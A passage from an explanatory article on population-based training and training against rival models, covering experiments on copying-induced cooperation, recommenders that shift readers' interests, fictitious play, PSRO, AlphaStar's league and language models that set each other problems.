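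The outcome depends on whether copying or the gradient has the stronger effect. Shorter intervals between copying steps give PBT more chances to copy cooperators before the gradient changes them. Larger populations tend to include more extreme learners. Each learner's parameter starts at a random value from a bell curve, so the most cooperative of 10 learners typically cooperates about 82% of the time at first, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. The gradient also changes extreme learners more slowly, because for this kind of policy it shrinks as the probability of cooperating approaches 0 or 1. At 96%, it pushes the parameter toward defection only about a quarter as hard as at 82%.

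Krueger and colleagues imagine five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. After each round, a copy of the best learner replaces the worst, so defectors can spread briefly.

In the first round the defector earns 0.5 and the others earn 0, so a copy of it replaces one of the cooperators. In the second round the new defector earns 0.5, because the previous move in its game was cooperation, while the original defector earns −0.5. From the third round on, both earn −0.5 and the cooperators earn 0. If we continue the example by the same rule, cooperators replace both defectors within three more rounds.

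The same thing happened in a prediction task without any game. Each learner had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if a learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number became exactly 0 in the next round, which made it easier to predict. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 immediately adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, so plain gradient training kept the prediction low. With PBT and large populations, learners often predicted more than 0.5 despite the added error.

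### Private and shared benefits

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round. Cooperating then helps only the next learner in that copy, while defecting gains a learner 0.5 relative to the others. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

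Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had made a closely related point in an online discussion. Another participant had argued that evolutionary algorithms tend to produce models that sacrifice present performance for future performance. In that participant's example, a large value of one parameter led a model to make predictions that made the next examples easier. Demski replied that if all the models receive the same examples, the next round becomes easier for all of them. The models with the large parameter value gain no advantage, so selection doesn't make them more common. The other participant agreed and withdrew the argument.

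Suppose an action lowers a learner's score by 0.5 now and raises scores by 1 in the next round. If only that learner benefits, it will be 1 ahead of otherwise equal rivals in the next round, and an outer loop that copies models at that point will favour it. If ten learners share an environment, all ten scores rise by 1 and the ranking in that round doesn't change. The action's only effect on relative scores is then that the learner fell 0.5 behind in the earlier round. A population can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour only if the benefit goes more to the learner that acted, or to its copies, than to its rivals.

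### The same effect without PBT

To test whether PBT itself was responsible, Krueger and colleagues replaced it with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and adjusted the parameter to increase the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared when T was greater than 1 but not when T was 1, because a total over two or more rounds includes part of the later loss of reward from defecting. Gradients can therefore favour cooperation too, if the score they improve covers enough rounds.

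This control doesn't explain why PBT produced cooperation even when it copied models after every round. Another control suggests that the cause in that case is the correlation between a learner's past and present moves. The researchers trained a single learner with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. They gave no weight to future rewards, and the learner made a random move 10% of the time.

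If the learner has mostly been cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. If it has mostly been defecting, most of its defections follow defection and earn −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection on average, although defection would be better after any given move. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. This required starting it with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and without that memory it always defected.

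So both ways PBT produced cooperation also occur without PBT. Comparing learners with different histories makes the second easy to trigger, but a single learner can make the same mistake if it ignores how its past behaviour affected its rewards.

### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender was a small network that learned by gradient descent to predict clicks. Whenever it put an article at the top of the page for one type of reader, that type became more interested in similar articles. Readers also used the service more if they liked what it showed them.

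The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own simulated readers, and ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without. In the PBT trials, the outer loop copied the more accurate models every ten steps but didn't change any settings, so its effects came only from copying weights. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers shift more quickly toward a single type.

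Faster learning could explain some of this, since a more accurate recommender may affect its readers more even if nothing selects for that effect. But among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with PBT had changed their readers more when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was low. This supports the claim that copying favoured models that made their readers easier to predict. However, the simulation was built so that recommendations change readers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real service.

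Context swapping didn't solve the problem here. The groups of readers diverged during training, so a model that suited one group might not suit the next. Swapping mostly made learning harder in trials without PBT, and it hardly affected the changes in readers in trials with PBT.

### Behaviour and goals

*non myopia stories*, a later post, describes six ways AIs might come to care about results beyond their training episodes, and cites these experiments as evidence for one of them. It imagines 100 stamp-collecting AIs. Gradient descent updates them every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop copies the best 50 over the worst 50. The post argues that the outer loop will select AIs that maximise stamps over the whole period.

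A commenter objected that such training would produce AIs that repeat behaviour that led to stamps in the past, rather than plan to get as many as possible. Another replied that planners would win because they can adapt before suffering losses. Krueger and colleagues' game can't settle this dispute, but it shows that far-sighted behaviour can arise without planning. Its learners had only one parameter and couldn't represent the next round, yet copying still made them cooperate.

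The post also suggests that developers act as an outer loop when they adjust their training methods and keep the versions that work best. It describes this as weaker selection than PBT, because developers compare fewer models, and leaves open whether it is strong enough to make an AI care about later episodes. The argument about private benefits implies that it would also matter whether a model's actions improved results for only its own successors or for every candidate.

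## What does training against rival models add?

In population-based training, models compete for places in the population, but one model's actions don't usually change another's score. In a game, each player's actions affect its opponent's score. A model can win every game against one opponent and lose every game against another, so its fitness depends on which opponents are present and how often it meets them.

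The simplest way to train such a program is self-play, in which a model plays against its current self and gradient steps make its winning moves more likely. Self-play has worked very well in chess and Go. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play suits games that are roughly transitive, meaning each player has a single level of strength and the stronger player tends to win.

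In a transitive game, whatever helps against one opponent helps against all of them, so the choice of opponent doesn't change which player is best, only how quickly training finds that player. In the Elo chess rating system, the slope of the winning probability P with respect to strength is proportional to P(1 − P). A player that wins 99% of its games therefore gets about one twenty-fifth of the training signal it would get from an equal opponent, which self-play always provides.

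### Going in circles

Rock–paper–scissors has no best player, so a learner that repeatedly trains to beat its own latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the learner gets no better overall. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, though few games are purely one or the other.

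The table compares this learner with one that responds to the average of all its earlier strategies and breaks ties by switching strategy. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The last column shows the best possible opponent's average score per game against a player that picks at random from the second learner's strategies so far.

| Round | Answer to the latest strategy | Answer to the average of earlier ones | Best opponent's winnings against the pool |
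|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1/3 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1/6 |
| 7 | rock | rock | 1/7 |
| 8 | paper | rock | 1/8 |
| 9 | scissors | rock | 1/9 |

The second learner's newest strategy remains just as easy to beat, but its pool of strategies keeps getting harder to beat. After 100 rounds, no opponent can win more than 1/100 of a point per game against the pool.

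A pool of the first learner's strategies would also be safe here, but only because every win counts the same. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the safe mixture would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The first learner would still follow the same loop, and a player who used its three strategies equally often would lose, on average, a third of a point per game against an opponent who always played rock.

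### Choosing opponents from the past

The second learner's method is called fictitious play and dates from 1951. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the pool's exploitability, the amount a worst-case opponent wins against it, shrinks to zero in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Double oracle, a method from 2003, chooses the mixture more carefully. It calculates how to mix the policies found so far so that none of them can exploit the mixture, then trains the next policy against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts from rock, it adds paper. The safe choice between rock and paper is always paper, so it adds scissors next, and then mixes all three equally. It reaches this solution with three policies, while fictitious play only approaches it. But some games force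 double oracle to find every policy. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that the number of policies limits the number of rounds. That limit is of little use when each policy is a setting of a neural network, because there are so many possible settings.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined these methods into policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The algorithm starts with one policy per player and repeats four steps:

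1. It plays the policies in the pool against one another and records the average results.
2. From these results it calculates how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
3. It trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. It adds the new policy to the pool.

The probabilities in step 2 determine which method this is. Always choosing the newest policy gives the endless loop, equal probabilities give fictitious play, and the safe mixture gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also tried a version of the replicator equation that keeps every policy above a minimum share, and it did best among their options in a small poker game. This version selects among a fixed list of variants, but it only changes how often each policy is played and never removes one from the pool.

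Training against a mixture of policies also helps when agents play with others they did not train with. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a small maze, then paired agents from runs that differed only in their seed. On the smallest map, the average total reward fell from 30.4 for pairs that had trained together to 20.0 for the new pairs (34%). On the largest map, it fell by 72%. When the agents had trained against mixtures of policies from up to ten levels, the losses were 6% and 15%.

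Those figures are for agents that draw a policy from the mixture before each game. When agents used only the highest-level policy, the losses were 15% and 12%, so a single network kept much of the benefit. In an apple-collecting game, where the players hardly needed to respond to each other, there was almost no loss to begin with.

The exact mixture of past opponents may matter less than including them at all. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several methods on games in which players divide limited resources between contests. Training against an equal mixture of past policies worked about as well as training against the safe mixture, and both did far better than self-play.

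### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) applied these ideas to a video game in which two players build armies while seeing only part of the map. Its system, AlphaStar, was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

They trained 12 learners by reinforcement learning, starting each from a network that imitated human games. From time to time, a frozen copy of a learner joined the league as an opponent. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players. The 12 learners had different jobs:

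- **Main agents.** These three, one for each of the game's races, played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
- **Main exploiters.** These three looked for weaknesses in the main agents. They practised on earlier versions when they were winning less than 20% of the time. After adding a copy to the league, each restarted from the imitation network.
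- **League exploiters.** These six looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. They had a 25% chance of restarting whenever they added a copy.

When main agents played past opponents, they mostly met the ones they found hardest. The probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. An opponent that always loses is never chosen, and with p = 1, an opponent that wins half its games against the agent is chosen five times as often as one that wins a tenth.

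Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in shorter runs with one map and one race. The first table shows the effect of adding exploiters. Its last column shows how well each league's best mixture of players does against the other leagues.

| Learners in the league | Elo rating of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
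| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

A gap of 284 Elo points means winning about 84% of games. Part of this gain may come from the exploiters' additional training, but the exploiters were meant to find weaknesses, and the large improvement in the last column suggests that they did.

The second table compares ways of choosing opponents when there are only main agents. Its last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

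| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half current self, half hard past players | 1540 | 71% |
| Current self | 1519 | 46% |
| Hard past players | 1273 | about 70% |
| All past players equally | 1143 | about 70% |

Self-play produced an agent with almost as high an Elo rating as the mixed method did, but the agent lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. Including past opponents in training prevented this, although training only against them was much slower because many of the games were too easy or out of date. In this test, self-play accounted for most of the agent's strength, and the pool of past opponents mainly added robustness.

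The results of training against rivals also depended heavily on what the learners started with. Without any human data, training reached an Elo rating of only 149, compared with 936 for the imitation network before it had played any training games. A learner that knows only ground units will usually lose when it first tries aircraft, so competition discourages it from trying them. Human games supplied strategies that the league could improve, much as marine sticklebacks supplied the low-plate allele.

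### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues made more use of copying in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained 30 agents to play a team game in which each side tries to steal the other's flag. Agents played with and against others of similar skill, while population-based training selected among them and adjusted the rewards each agent received for events during the game.

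A team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for 12 hours and still won only 25% of games. Agents trained by self-play with hand-designed rewards were weaker, but they also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the difference in strength came from copying or from having varied opponents.

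### Can a single model avoid the loop?

Rudolph and colleagues doubted that games with hidden information need a pool. They compared seven algorithms on five such games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

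Three general-purpose gradient methods, including PPO, did best. They used plain self-play with carefully chosen settings. The fictitious-play method came close in a few cases, but PSRO was mostly far behind. One reason is the amount of computation PSRO needs, since it has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for each new policy.

The successful methods all discourage a policy from becoming too predictable and limit the size of each step. In magnetic mirror descent, one of the three, each update maximises

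expected reward − α × distance from a reference policy − (1/η) × distance from the current policy

where α sets the strength of the pull towards the reference, η is the step size, and the reference can simply be choosing at random. In rock–paper–scissors, a steady pull towards equal thirds turns the closed loop of the replicator equation into an inward spiral, so a single policy can reach the safe mixture without remembering any past opponent. In games where the safe mixture is uneven, the pull also shifts the end point, so its strength matters.

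This is strong evidence against assuming that self-play must cycle. But Rudolph and colleagues tested the original versions of fictitious play and PSRO, stopped after 10 million steps, and used four similar games that are much smaller than StarCraft. AlphaStar's learners had a similar pull towards the network that imitated humans, and agents trained by self-play still forgot earlier opponents.

A single network can also represent a whole pool of players. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained a network that receives a description of the mixture of opponents it should respond to. The network plays a different policy for each description, so one parameter vector can represent eight players that train against one another.

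They tested it on a version of rock–paper–scissors in which players walk around collecting hidden items. The single network's eight policies beat pools of eight separately trained ones, even when those had received twice as many gradient updates. Skills learned for one policy were available to the rest. A network that started from random weights couldn't learn to beat a mixture of strong policies, but one that inherited parts of the shared network could. In simulated football, where general skill matters more than choosing the right counter-strategy, training came to resemble ordinary self-play.

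### Language models that set one another problems

Researchers now use similar methods to produce training problems for language models. In Absolute Zero Reasoner, one model writes programming problems and solves them, while a computer checks the answers. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) found that the problems tended to become too easy. By step 100, the model was writing problems about a program that only multiplied its input by three.

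Teachers set problems, and separate students solved them. A student earned 1 for a correct answer. A teacher earned the fraction of attempts that failed, so a problem solved in a quarter of attempts earned 0.75. If every attempt failed, the teacher earned nothing, which removed any benefit from setting impossible problems.

Each teacher and student was an adapter, a small set of weights added to the same frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main experiment used four teachers and four students, and the algorithm replaced the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student every ten steps. Each replacement was either an altered copy of a good adapter or a combination of two.

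The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on ten programming and mathematics tests, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench alone. The runs with eight of each had half as much training as the others.

| Set-up | Teachers, all tests | Students, all tests | Students, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 38.8 | 14.3 |
| One model in both roles | 42.3 | 42.3 | 16.5 |
| One teacher and one student | 44.9 | 45.4 | 17.3 |
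| Four of each | 44.9 | 45.5 | 27.4 |
| Eight of each | 42.6 | 42.5 | 20.9 |

Separating the roles accounts for the whole improvement in average score over a single model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call this separation "the primary driver". Moving from one pair to four greatly improved the LiveCodeBench score, but on the other nine tests the single pair scored about one point higher.

Even the benefit of separation is uncertain. The single model's average has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is larger than its gap to the pair. The paper also gives two different sets of results for that model. Each adapter received the same amount of training, so the set-up with four of each used about eight times as much in total as the single model.

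The training records support the explanation better than the test scores do. With four teachers and four students, the teachers' programs became more complex, while the single model's became simpler. Students' success rates repeatedly fell as teachers found harder problems and rose again as students caught up.

Other recent methods try to keep training useful with fewer models. *SPELL* (2025) has one language model write questions about long documents, answer them and check the answers. *π-Play* (2026) trains an examiner and a student, and uses a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. If each update moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the student's current weights, roughly the last 69 updates account for half of the weighting in the average. The teacher therefore retains something of the student's past, but it is only one policy, so it can't replace a pool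 of different opponents.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also describe methods that change the models' information or goals. GASP bases its problems on real ones that the student can't yet solve, and SPICE gives the problem-setter documents that the student can't see. Either could make problems harder without a large population.

Sharing weights between roles seems to have helped in NeuPL and hurt in PopuLoRA. One possible reason is that NeuPL's policies all played the same game and could use the same skills, whereas PopuLoRA's two roles, setting problems and solving them, are different tasks. NeuPL's network also received the mixture of opponents to prepare for as an input, which gave each policy a distinct aim.

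### Rivals, memory and copying

All these methods have frequency-dependent fitness, which a single model gets from self-play. It can keep a model improving, but it also causes the loop. Having many variants at once doesn't remove the loop, because the shares of rock, paper and scissors still cycle under the replicator equation. Only their average over time settles to equal thirds, which is why fictitious play has to keep a record of old strategies.

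There is much less evidence that differential reproduction matters. AlphaStar's frozen players had no offspring, and the algorithm never deleted them for losing. Successful exploiters could add a copy to the league sooner, but they all restarted from the same imitation network. An earlier version, which DeepMind (2019) announced in January, was closer to reproduction because new players branched from existing ones.

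An exact copy of an opponent gives the learner nothing new to beat. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding one doesn't change the set of possible mixtures of opponents. After nine rounds, the pool in the rock–paper–scissors example contains four copies of rock, two of paper and three of scissors. One copy of each, chosen with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, would train the next player in the same way.

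Copying can still help if the copies keep learning, as they do in Capture the Flag and PopuLoRA. Creus Castanyer and colleagues combined adapters trained on different types of programming problem, and after about 20 more training steps the combined adapter could solve both types about as well as its parents. Interbreeding brings useful alleles together in a similar way. But the researchers did not run the full method with replacement switched off, so replacement's effect on the final scores is unknown.
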